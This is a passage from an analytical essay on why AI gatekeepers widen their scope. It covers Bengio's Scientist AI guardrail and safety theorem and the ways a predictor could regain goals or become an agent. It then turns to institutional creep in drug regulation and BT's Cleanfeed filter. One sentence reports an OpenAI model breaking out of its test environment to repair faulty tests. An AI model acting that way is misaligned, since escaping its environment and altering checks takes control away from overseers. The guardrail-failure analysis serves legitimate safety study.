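Consequence invariance rules out this predictor because the walk works the same way when left and right are swapped. An invariant predictor must therefore push the walk equally hard in opposite directions at opposite positions. The probabilities it announces at −3 and +3 must add up to 1, and at 0 it must announce 0.5.

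| Predictor | Announces at −3 | Announces at 0 | Announces at +3 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards +5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Pushes outwards from 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the symmetry doesn't protect zero, which is its own mirror image, so an invariant predictor can hold the marker near zero forever. (In a variant where the line is a circle and a random offset sets the marker's starting position, no position is special and an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them.) Second, the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and on whether the predictor's limited language can express the mirrored events. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

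The caveat matters a lot for a gate. Left and right are interchangeable on the line, but "the city checks grants" and "the city doesn't check grants" are not, because the city's past makes one of them likelier and each would lead to different events. The example shows that the definition can exclude steering in a symmetrical toy world, but it doesn't identify a symmetry that would exclude steering in a city hall.

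### The guardrail rule and the safety theorem

A predictor only estimates. To make a gatekeeper of it, Bengio and colleagues surround it with ordinary code, which they call a scaffold, and give the code a rule, which they call a guardrail. People first name a harmful event H in plain language. For each answer or action, the predictor estimates the probability of H if the gate releases it and the probability if the gate withholds it. The rule compares the two in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the release when

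logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

Let H be "public money reaches a sanctioned person this year", and suppose the predictor gives H a probability of 1% if the gate blocks a certain payment and 1.5% if the gate allows it. The difference is 0.41 on a natural-log scale, so the payment passes if the threshold α is 0.5 and fails if α is 0.4.

The rule counts only the harm that a release adds, which assumes that withholding is the safe default. Where withholding is also risky, as it is in many cases for a city that pays care workers, the threshold needs separate analysis. Small increases can also add up. If ten payments each raised the log-odds by 0.41, the probability of H would rise from 1% to about 38%, even though every payment had passed at α = 0.5. The paper therefore adds a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole run of decisions. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use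 behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe.

The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

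P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines once we grant that such a C exists, so the theorem is only as strong as the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a gate on a mental-health chatbot would have to approve a hundred harmful turns of conversation with each of a hundred users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all ten thousand would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 2025 paper has a similar argument about hidden agendas. A theory of the world that includes a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, and every ten extra bits make its prior probability about a thousand times lower.

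The figure with all the zeros is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the illustration probably makes the case look stronger than it is, because trained networks make related errors. If the city's checker wrongly learned that family firms are harmless, that one mistake could lead it to approve ten thousand payments. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely change the loss.

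Consequence invariance should keep C small, because without a signal pointing at harm, training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could train many predictors to similar levels of loss and search for dangerous ones, which might refute the claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

The theorem also measures danger by what the posterior would predict, and the wider safety argument assumes that the posterior itself would be safe behind the gate. If the city's data contain nothing about shell companies, the ideal predictor will approve them, and the predictor won't be dangerous by the paper's definition.

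The argument doesn't cover harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, or from honest mistakes that form no coordinated pattern. It also doesn't cover harm from agentic systems built on top of the predictor, and LawZero describes building such systems as the direction of its current research.

People also decide what the gate blocks. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of H as a normative decision for humans, and A_safe as a standard that the designer sets. Plain language makes these choices easy to revise. To extend a proof checker from sanctions to tax debts, somebody has to write a new formal rule and perhaps a new world model. With Scientist AI, the operator could change H to "public money reaches a sanctioned person or a tax debtor" and put the question to the same predictor the same day. The theorem would apply, however, only if training had covered questions about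 the new event.

Vague rules further increase what the gate blocks. In the 2025 design, the checker considers the plausible readings of a rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose a rule against "harm to residents" has three plausible readings, each of which alone would block a different 5% of payments. The gate could then block 15% of payments, without anyone voting for that strictness and without any goal-seeking.

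### Four ways for goal-seeking to return

An AI that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues discussed the long-standing worry that such a system might come to use this influence. For example, if it aimed to be accurate over the long run, it would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Even if designers leave goals out of a predictor, they can reintroduce them through how they train, connect or use it. Neither paper on Scientist AI discusses a gatekeeper's scope, so the results of the two tests of source in each case are inferred from the mechanisms the papers describe.

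The most direct way goal-seeking can return is through retraining on outcomes. Suppose the city has two checkers that fit its past records equally well. It runs each for six months in a different district and keeps the one whose forecasts prove more accurate. One of them rates small importers as risky. The gate blocks the importers' payments, they run short of cash, and some sell their businesses to whoever will buy, including sanctioned people. The ratings now look accurate, so the city keeps that checker. This process selects for checkers that make their own forecasts come true, and if the city repeats it every year, it may end up with one that is very good at doing so.

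Consequence invariance forbids that selection, but the 2026 paper allows the city to learn from what happened. The city can record that the gate blocked an importer's payments in March and that the importer sold a half share in June, then add the record to a larger dataset for a later training run. Every candidate must then explain the same records, including the old gate's part in the sale, and no candidate gains from having caused the recorded events.

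The ban will be hard to keep in practice because it also covers using outcomes to choose future predictors, which ordinary procurement does. For example, a council might renew a firm's contract because sanctions cases fell while its gate was in use. To respect the ban, the council would have to compare products only on fixed historical data and ignore how well they seemed to work.

The gate can grow stricter each year even if the council does nothing after setting up a yearly contest, so the frozen-operator test indicates an intrinsic source. The tightening stops if engineers freeze the checker. Drift from nightly retraining would give the same two results, so an auditor also has to find out whether anything in the loop scores a checker by what happened after its verdicts.

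Self-fulfilling predictions give a predictor room to choose even if nobody retrains it. Suppose the gate publishes its risk ratings. If it rates a firm at 2%, banks lend to the firm and the risk stays at 2%. If it rates the firm at 30%, the banks withdraw, the firm gets desperate, and the risk rises to 30%. Either rating would be accurate once published, and the 2025 paper warns that a purely predictive AI would then effectively be free to pick one. The paper suggests asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer, but the city wants to know what will happen in the real world, where it acts on the answer. An imaginary world can also contradict the data. Any probability is then formally acceptable, and the paper recommends that the gate reject such questions.

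The 2026 paper requires instead that a published prediction still be the predictor's answer after the predictor accounts for the effect of publishing it. Where several predictions meet this condition, the scaffold picks one by an explicit, audited criterion, such as the lowest predicted probability of H. This puts a small goal back into the gatekeeper, because the code now ranks futures by how harmful they are. However, it ranks only the futures that one forecast could bring about, and an auditor can read the rule. If the choice is left to the network's weights and they favour alarming forecasts, more firms will fail the check without any action by the operator. With a written criterion, the operator would have to change the rule to shift the choice towards alarming forecasts.

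Memory can also turn a predictor into an agent. An agent needs somewhere to keep its goals and its picture of its situation, so in both papers the predictor is stateless, meaning nothing carries over from one question to the next. The 2025 paper explains that feeding the predictor's own outputs and new observations into the next question would undo this. The city has a good reason to do something close to that, because a sanctioned man could split £40,000 into forty invoices of £1,000, and a checker that sees each invoice alone may pass them all. The 2026 guardrail would let the checker see the earlier invoices, since it allows a history of past queries in the context.

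A ledger of dates, payees and amounts, kept by ordinary code, seems fairly harmless. Free-text notes that the checker writes for use in later checks are riskier, because a plan could persist in them. An auditor could hold the operator's behavior fixed and run two copies of the checker for several months, one with the notes and one without. If scope grows only in the copy with notes, the growth comes from the checker rather than the operator, and deleting the notes should remove it.

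The fourth way is to wrap the predictor in a program that plans. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and has other software carry out the answers. Each answer could be an honest prediction, but together the predictor and the software would be an agent. The city's engineers might write a script that asks each morning what a dedicated protector of public money would do, then carries out as much of the answer as it can, from opening an inquiry to drafting a rule for the council to sign. The predictor alone passes the frozen-operator test because its answers to fixed questions never change, but the gatekeeper as a whole fails because the script supplies a goal about the treasury and the means to pursue it. An auditor who tests only the predictor would miss this failure.

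The script may not be necessary. The short post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan within its controller's resources should consider the most capable of them, which may be the tool itself. A council that asked the predictor how best to protect public money might get the honest answer that it should put the predictor in charge. If the council did so, freezing the council would have prevented the growth, even though the idea came from the machine.

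### Why operators may prefer an agent

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will naturally turn tools into agents because agents outperform tools. Gwern takes the distinction from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both tools and agents calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person to consider, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action.

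Gwern's economic argument is that the gain from removing a person from a process grows as the AI doing the rest improves. If the person accounts for half the time the process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. The same reasoning applies to the clerk who reviews the city's rejected payments. The obvious improvement is to let the gate handle its own rejections by writing to the supplier, requesting documents, or holding the account until they arrive.

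The other argument is that agents will be better at the tool's own job of drawing inferences. A system that can choose its data learns more from less, just as a trial that checks results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the cases a fixed design needs. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. This matters for a verifier, which was safe partly because it did nothing to widen its inputs. A checker that can request bank records when a payment looks doubtful will probably judge better than one that always gets the same file, so its operator will have a good reason to allow such requests.

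Bengio and colleagues partly address this by letting the predictor's scaffold search databases or run tools when this reduces error on the question at hand, provided that the results enter only as information. If a learned component selects the searches, its success should be measured by fit to the training objective, never by an effect on the world. A checker could then look up a firm in the company register but would have no incentive to lobby for a better register. More access would still help such a component, since one more database nearly always reduces error a little. The safeguard works only while engineers keep the list of permitted searches fixed and nothing carries over between questions.

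The economic argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what people buy. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and people buy a gate for its restraint. But according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards. If agents are better at inference, an operator who insists on a pure predictor may end up with a guardrail less capable than the agent it checks. One reply is that current models got most of their ability from training on large fixed datasets, so the best predictor may not need to act. The dispute depends on how much ability comes from choosing data and how much from having a lot of it, and the answer may differ between tasks such as checking sanctions and finding software flaws.

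A city that wanted a learned checker soon would probably have to start from an existing model. The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train a predictor from scratch, but the 2026 paper specifies requirements for it without a completed training recipe. In the short term, the 2025 plan adapts existing language models as guardrails, although their training includes the imitation and the reward for approval that Scientist AI is designed to avoid. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to get more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if engineers don't intend it. Its examples include an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair faulty tests. This is a reason for caution about the checkers a city could buy today, but it is little evidence about a predictor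 with consequence-invariant training, which nobody has tested at that scale.

The "want" in Gwern's title is figurative. A predictor without goals doesn't want to become an agent, and if the operator is frozen, it stays a tool for as long as it runs. The pressure toward agents acts on the people who choose between products and decide what to connect, so by the tests it is an institutional source, though what it produces may be an intrinsic one. In the city's records, the change might appear as a software upgrade that cut the backlog of rejected payments.

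## Why the people who run a checker widen it

A city council can give its checker more authority by its own decisions, without turning the checker into an agent. Most of the reasons for such decisions are ordinary, and they would apply to an honest council that only wanted to keep public money away from sanctioned people.

### Creep and open extension

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications use the term "function creep" every year but that nobody had analysed the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". By this definition, the system must end up doing a different kind of job without people noticing the change as it happens.

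Suppose the city's gate starts by blocking payments to sanctioned accounts. In its second year the council adds firms that refuse to name their owners, because they may be fronts. In the third year it adds firms that file their accounts late, because late filers sometimes have owners to hide, and in the fourth, firms that are late with their taxes. Each addition is a small step from the one before. By the end the gate enforces tax law, and the council has never debated whether a sanctions gate should do that. Koops argues that the word "creep" draws attention to this kind of change, which looks linear but isn't, and that people who use the word are calling for the missing debate.

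If the council had voted in public to block payments to tax debtors, the gate's rules would have widened at least as much, but the extension would have been openly authorised. A change counts as creep because of how it comes about, regardless of its size. A single public vote can widen a gate more than ten years of creep, though it gives opponents a date and a text to object to.

Some changes are made openly but have effects that nobody foresaw. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that runs its traffic, energy, sanitation and policing on one platform. Encouraged by early gains, the city authorises an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment then shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well, patrols concentrate where earlier patrols recorded the most incidents, and no official can fully explain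 the trade-offs. A verifier doesn't optimise as Santoro's platform does, so the nearest equivalent for the city's gate would be a routine vote to adopt an updated world model that happens to rate small importers as riskier.

Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so new uses are normal rather than exceptional. He says the word "creep" wrongly suggests that somebody had the system's functions under control. His argument helps explain why a gate takes on new uses, but it goes too far when applied to verifiers, because some of them are much harder to repurpose than others.

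### Why the next rule is cheap

Most of the cost of a verifier comes before it checks anything. Suppose the city paid £2 million to connect its payment systems to a verifier and test the connection, and that each further rule costs £20,000. A rule that recovers £100,000 a year in unpaid tax would take about twenty years to pay for a new verifier, so nobody would have built one for that purpose. Added to an existing verifier, the same rule pays for itself in under three months, so the council may adopt it without caring any more about unpaid tax than it did before.

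The same arithmetic applies to adding departments. A department using the gate alone pays the full £2 million, but ten sharing it pay £200,000 each, so the finance director has a reason to recruit the other nine. Low cost therefore leads the people who run a gate to apply more rules, cover more actions and bind more people, and they do so fastest where the gate works well. In Kornweitz's workplace example, an employer that installs a system to control access to company grounds can later use it to track attendance or detect whether workers wear face masks.

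The cost of adding a rule depends on the verifier. A program that compares account numbers with a sanctions list can't find tax debtors until somebody connects it to the tax register. Adding a formal rule to a proof checker may cost far more than £20,000. A predictor like Scientist AI comes closest to Kornweitz's description, because its operator can simply reword the harmful event. ARIA currently aims to make formal verification cheap enough for wide use. If it succeeds, the cost of adding a rule to a proof checker would move closer to that of a predictor. Cheaper specifications would help operators add bad rules as well as good ones.

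### Blame for harm and blame for delay

An operator can also make a gate stricter without changing its rule, and has a reason to do so if people blame operators more for the harm they let through than for the good they block.

Suppose a harmful payment costs the city 100 and a legitimate one is worth 10. The verifier estimates the probability p that a payment is harmful. The operator answers for all of the harm, but bears only a share f of the benefit that the city loses when the gate blocks a legitimate payment. Blocking is then the better choice for the operator when

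100p > 10f(1 − p), which means p > 10f / (100 + 10f)

| Share of lost benefit the operator bears (f) | Operator blocks above | A payment with 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | passes |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | passes |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | passes |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | fails |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | fails |

When the operator's share, f, falls below about 0.2, the operator switches from allowing the payment with 2% risk to blocking it. The payment is still worth making for the city, with an expected benefit of 9.8 against an expected harm of 2. If the gate blocks a thousand such payments in a year, the city avoids 2,000 in expected harm but gives up 9,800 in benefit. The verifier doesn't cause this loss. It estimates a 2% risk whatever the operator's share is, and that estimate may be accurate.

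Extra blame has the same effect as missing credit. If press coverage makes a harmful payment feel twice as bad, an operator who bears the full loss from wrongful blocks (f = 1) behaves like one with f = 0.5 and blocks above 4.8%. An official who remembers one scandal and has never met a supplier the gate turned away may believe in good faith that 1% is a prudent threshold.

The best-studied case is drug approval in the United States, where a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, points out that reporters can visit a child whom an approved drug has made ill, while the parents of a child whom an unapproved drug would have cured usually don't know that the drug exists. The essay quotes Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. His team was ready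 to recommend approving genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, asking him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong.

The essay also argues that a harmful approval tends to get corrected, because it leads to injuries, complaints and a review, while a wrongful rejection leaves nothing to investigate. The operator of any gate that blocks too much therefore gets little evidence of it, and a year of strict blocking without a scandal looks like success. *Drug Evaluations*, a paper that compares the two types of error, likewise holds that the American system puts enormous stress on avoiding bad approvals and largely ignores the loss from rejecting good drugs.

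This is mostly the testimony of critics, and it shows the motive better than the size of the effect. The economist Sam Peltzman measured the losses a stricter gate can cause in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of a 1962 law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a chemical formula not sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 each year from 1963 to 1970. A model fitted to the years before the law predicted about 41 a year without it. Fifteen years of data are weak support for such a model, but a comparison with Britain suggests the same effect. The American market received 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British market in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

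Peltzman estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300–400 million a year and saved at most about $150 million on drugs that didn't work. He put the net effect, including slightly higher prices, at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs. The stricter law also did little to improve the mix of drugs that were approved. California's public assistance programme covered 43% of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 and 29% of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. Evaluations by the American Medical Association were more favourable to the law. Peltzman took them to show that 20% of the drugs from the last years before the law were ineffective or no better than an alternative, compared with about 10% of later ones, though he thought the difference might be due to chance.

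These estimates value a drug by what people would pay for it and leave the law's effect on safety to a separate study. They also don't show why FDA officials were strict, since Congress had written the stricter rule. One of Peltzman's smaller findings bears more directly on motive. Hospitals were free to buy any approved drug, yet a year after launch the new drugs of 1960–62 had 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories and 14.0% of sales elsewhere. After four years hospitals had nearly caught up. Peltzman found this hard to explain, but suggested that hospital committees might be slow, or that a large institution might avoid risk because one wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity.

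### Agencies that gain from a larger remit

Officials may also want to widen a checker because doing so enlarges their own office. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen argued that the head of a public agency gains pay, standing and influence as the agency's budget grows, and that the agency knows its costs better than the politicians who fund it.

Suppose a gate that covers q departments is worth 20q − q² to the council and costs 10q to run, in units of £10,000. The council does best with five departments, where the gate is worth 75 and costs 50, a gain of 25. But if the office that runs the gate can make a single proposal that the council must accept or refuse, it will ask for ten departments and a budget of 100. The wider gate is also worth 100, so the council has no reason to refuse, but its gain falls to zero.

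Niskanen's critics disputed both the motive and the bargaining. Some economists replied that officials care about the slack between an agency's budget and its costs rather than the size of the budget, and Niskanen later accepted much of this. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials prefer a small, prestigious office to a large one full of routine work. James Q. Wilson, also a political scientist, thought that agencies value their autonomy and often avoid tasks that would bring them enemies. The council can also weaken the office's bargaining position by asking for separate prices for five, eight and ten departments.

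If the critics are right, the gate office will be selective about what it takes on. It may be glad to cover grants and contracts, which resemble its existing work, but reluctant to enforce a rule against "harm to residents" that would bring it hundreds of angry letters. We should then expect this mechanism to expand the range of actions and people the gate covers more than the set of rules it enforces.

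The FDA's budget gives some support to both sides. By Peltzman's figures, it grew by 6.6% a year after inflation from 1947 to 1962, by 18.0% a year in the two years after the new law, and by 4.4% a year from then until 1970. He estimated that $7–15 million of the 1970 budget of about $66 million was due to the law. The burst of growth fits Niskanen's theory, but an agency that has to judge every claim of effectiveness needs more reviewers whether or not its head wants a larger staff. The slower growth afterwards suggests that the agency didn't use each year's budget to demand a larger one.

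### Crises that leave powers behind

In 1987 the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in the growth of the United States government, which expanded during wars and depressions and then shrank afterward, but not all the way back. In a gatekeeper, the ratchet acts mainly by making temporary rules permanent. If each crisis adds ten rules to the city's gate and the council later repeals seven, five crises leave fifteen extra rules, even if every council meant to return to normal.

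The 1962 drug law shows another way a crisis widens a checker's authority. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value, but Peltzman doubts they would have led to a law without thalidomide, which had caused deformities in the babies of European mothers who took it. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use. The new law tightened control of such experiments, but it also required proof that drugs worked, which had nothing to do with the deformities, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions.

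The crisis brought the votes, but much of the content came from a campaign already under way. The same could easily happen in the city. If a newspaper revealed that a grant had reached a sanctioned man, the council might extend the gate to grants, and the finance director might add the rule about tax debtors that the council had declined to consider the year before.

A crisis can also loosen a gate. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that returns to the 1973 study with recent data, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The threshold formula suggests that officials moved quickly because nearly everyone in a pandemic knows what is being lost to delay, so regulators bear a much larger share of that loss. After a shock, regulators seem to move away from whichever error the public has just seen, such as a dangerous drug in the case of thalidomide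 or a missing vaccine in 2020.

### Requests from outside

Once a gate exists, people who neither built it nor pay for it can ask to use it. The police may want the names of payees the gate has rejected, a ministry may want its own list checked, and a bank may want the risk scores. Each request takes little effort to make. Before the city had a gate, it could truthfully say it had no way to help. Now it must either help or refuse, and if it refuses and something goes wrong, people will blame the official who said no. The asymmetry that lowers the threshold therefore also widens what the gate is used for.

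Such requests mainly widen the consequences of a verdict. A rejection that used to delay a payment now starts an inquiry, even though the rule and the threshold have not changed. Kornweitz points out that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the principle that data should be used only for the purpose for which it was collected, and that police may gain access to the records of other bodies, such as immigration services. The city's operator could oppose a wider use and still have to allow it.

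Outside interest in a system can do harm before anyone uses the system differently. Kornweitz describes how Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government after the World Food Programme, which held biometric records of aid recipients, announced a partnership with the American data company Palantir. Palantir had no access to the personal records, but the possibility of access still put the workers at risk because the government might act on it.

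### When the gate checks programs

Two papers from 2026 describe another source of pressure, which doesn't depend on anyone's incentives and arises when the gate has to judge computer programs. Suppose the city's payments AI begins to write scripts that schedule transfers, and the gate must decide which scripts may run.

A checker can use a list of banned scripts. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, take a harmful program p, leaving people to decide what counts as harmful, and call a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like p. Anyone can write an unlimited number of such programs by adding instructions to p that never run, so a finite list always misses some.

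This result defines danger by what a program does, not by its text, and puts no limit on a program's length. If the gate rejects scripts above a certain length, only finitely many dangerous scripts remain, but Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can list them for every length. If the gate also stops every script after a fixed number of steps, it can identify copies of p by running them. It will then miss a copy that idles until the time runs out, which does no harm on the city's computer but could do harm on one with a longer limit.

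Franco and Gershenson also show that, without such limits, no algorithm can block every copy of p and nothing else. An operator who insists on catching every copy must therefore block some harmless scripts too. Each new variant that gets past the list gives the operator a reason to add an entry, and after enough variants the operator will probably prefer a broad rule, such as a ban on any script that calls the bank's transfer function. Allowing only a few approved tools doesn't help if one of them can run code, because a dangerous program can then reach that tool as data. An operator who understands this has a reason to make the gate check the data too.

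The other method is to run only scripts that come with evidence of safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies rulebooks, which are gates that approve a program only on the basis of a finite certificate that a machine can check. He gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any feasible test run will look safe, but nobody can certify the program.

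Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, must fail to approve some safe ones. He assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory. For any given sound rulebook, he shows how to build a safe program that it misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program never performs the forbidden action, and the rulebook can't approve it even though it is safe. If the gate limits how long programs may run, it can decide every case, but a checker that is always right will sometimes need about as much time as the program is allowed.

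A certificate gate therefore turns away some harmless scripts however good its rules are. The staff who need those scripts will press the operator for more rules. The operator can always add one that certifies more safe scripts, though the rulebook will still miss others. Adding a new kind of proof makes the gate no less safe, but granting waivers can let unsafe scripts through with the safe ones.

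These pressures are unlikely to cancel out. A ban list fails by letting harmful scripts through, while a certificate gate fails by refusing harmless ones. An operator who bears a tenth of the harm from wrongful refusals will probably act within days when a harmful script gets past a ban list, but may leave a harmless script in a certificate gate's queue for months.

Neither theorem establishes how often the problem will arise. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the trouble comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The pressure will therefore be greatest if the proposer, or somebody who has gained control of it, writes scripts to defeat the gate. He also proves that a gatekeeper can do its job without judging every program, as long as a checkable list exists that contains everything the gate must admit and nothing it must refuse. The gate may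 admit or refuse scripts that fall into neither group. A city that decided beforehand which scripts it must admit would find it easier to turn down requests for broader bans and for waivers.

### What makes a gate shrink

The oldest limit on how much a gate blocks is the cost of running it. Suppose each blocked payment costs the gate office 2 in staff time for letters and phone calls, in the units of the threshold example. An operator with f = 0.1 then blocks only when 100p exceeds (1 − p) + 2, so the threshold rises from 1.0% to 3.0% and the payment with 2% risk goes through. The threshold rises because of the office's own costs, not because the operator cares more about suppliers. AI weakens this limit most where it saves the most staff time. If the office automates its letters and phone calls, the cost of a rejection falls towards zero and the threshold falls back towards 1.0%.

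Complaints affect f directly. They work better for payments than for drugs, since a caterer knows when the city hasn't paid her and can call the council. But firms that never bid for city work because they have heard about the gate don't complain. People who can't easily prove their innocence may also suffer more of the errors. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, model a regulator that knows less about a product than the firm that submits it, and they test the model on FDA approvals. When firms can test a product only briefly, the model predicts that wrongful rejections will fall mainly on small firms, for which testing is more expensive, and wrongful approvals on large ones. With long testing the pattern reverses. A payments gate that gives suppliers two days to send documents probably resembles the short-testing case, so it would tend to wrongly reject the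 suppliers with the least influence at city hall.

Complainants do better when they are organised. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* names AIDS patients as a rare group that made officials suffer for withholding approval, though even then the officials could say they were only doing their job. It also credits the 1990s reforms, especially the new fees on drug companies, with reducing wrongful rejections without raising the share of approved drugs that companies later had to withdraw. Others criticised the FDA in those years for approving drugs too fast.

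Research can reveal harm to people who don't know they have a complaint, but it works slowly. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, the Economic Report to Congress cited his numbers in 1975, thirteen years after the law passed, when it urged a thorough overhaul of drug regulation. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when regulators lowered the barriers for generic drugs in 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

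Courts can restrain an operator, but they are poorly placed to judge how strict a checker should be. Vincent Kleinfeld, a Washington lawyer who worked on drug approval, wrote in 1970 that hardly one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it claimed that a product was dangerous. The government's lawyer had only to ask whether the judge wished to take responsibility for overruling the agency. This is one lawyer's impression, but the problem would be the same for a payments gate. A judge deciding whether a 1% threshold is too strict must weigh her own view of the risk against the verifier's estimate and the operator's experience. She can more easily decide whether the city's by-law covers grants at all, because she can read the by-law. Courts are therefore more likely to stop an operator from extending the gate to new actions or people than from tightening the threshold.

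Other agencies have reasons to object. The procurement office will resent a gate that can overturn its choice of contractor, and the tax office may not want another department to collect its debts. Niskanen recommended competition between agencies as a remedy for their growth. But this protection ends if the tax office and the gate office agree to share the gate. The tax office then gets its rule, the gate office gets a larger budget, and a supplier who owes tax loses the officials who were most likely to object.

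## What happened to the scope of existing filters and databases

The city's gate is imaginary, but for more than twenty years governments and companies have run filters and databases that have no goals of their own. Statutes, judgments and statistics record who asked to expand these systems and what they were granted. Some of the systems grew far beyond their original purpose, while others kept to it or shut down.

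### BT's filter, from child abuse images to counterfeit goods

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, began to block its customers' access to child abuse images, although no law required it to. The security researcher Richard Clayton explains on Light Blue Touchpaper that BT's filter, Cleanfeed, first diverts web traffic bound for certain internet addresses to a separate machine, which then refuses requests for particular pages. Cleanfeed checks requests against a list and either allows or refuses them, so it is about as far from a guardian agent as a protective system can be.

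BT knew that others might want to use its Cleanfeed filter. In 2004, a BT director said that if the pressure to extend it became too great, the company "would simply cancel the project" (McIntyre 2011, in *Newzbin2*). He also thought a copyright holder was unlikely to choose BT as the provider to sue.

Seven years later six film studios, including Disney and Warner Brothers, did that. They wanted to stop access to Newzbin2, a members-only site that helped people find pirated films. The studios had already won an injunction against its predecessor, Newzbin, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Newzbin then moved out of the court's reach and carried on. So the studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2. They relied on a section of British copyright law that, according to *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011), film studios had never before used successfully against an internet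 provider. A film industry representative said the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology.

The judge agreed that the existing filter made the request reasonable, saying the order merely required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that the block was feasible and did not claim that it would be too expensive. McIntyre argues that, without Cleanfeed, BT might also have been able to object that a blocking order had no clear legal basis and that its duties under the order would be unclear.

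The final order, reprinted in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), gave BT 14 days to comply. It covered the site's known addresses and any other address whose "sole or predominant purpose" was to give access to the site. The studios or their agents would notify BT of the addresses in writing, and BT needed their written consent to suspend the filter without breaching the order. BT therefore lost its planned safeguard of switching the filter off on its own. The studios also took on part of the operator's job, since they now supplied entries for the list.

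Extending Cleanfeed to Newzbin2 had one benefit for auditors. Until 2011, anyone who found a flaw in the filter would have reached a child abuse site and might have faced a criminal investigation. Viewing Newzbin2 broke no law, so, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will LBT be blocked?* points out, researchers could at last test how well the filter worked, starting with whether an encrypted connection would bypass it.

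The next request came from makers of luxury goods, who in late 2014 asked the High Court to make the main internet providers block sites that sold counterfeits, according to 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case* (2018). The copyright section doesn't cover trade marks, so they relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions, and the court agreed. They had identified 46,000 sites selling counterfeits, according to HGF's *Paying the price of a blocking order* (2018), though that figure measures potential demand for blocking, not how many sites providers blocked. Parliament had legislated for copyright injunctions but never voted on blocking for trade marks.

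The providers appealed over who should pay for blocking. Courts had treated it as a normal cost of running an internet business, but in June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the trade mark owners must cover it. CMS Law-Now's *Supreme Court shifts the cost burden for blocking orders* (2018) quotes the principle that an innocent intermediary is ordinarily entitled to have the rights holder pay its compliance costs. The providers still had to pay the litigation costs, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) notes.

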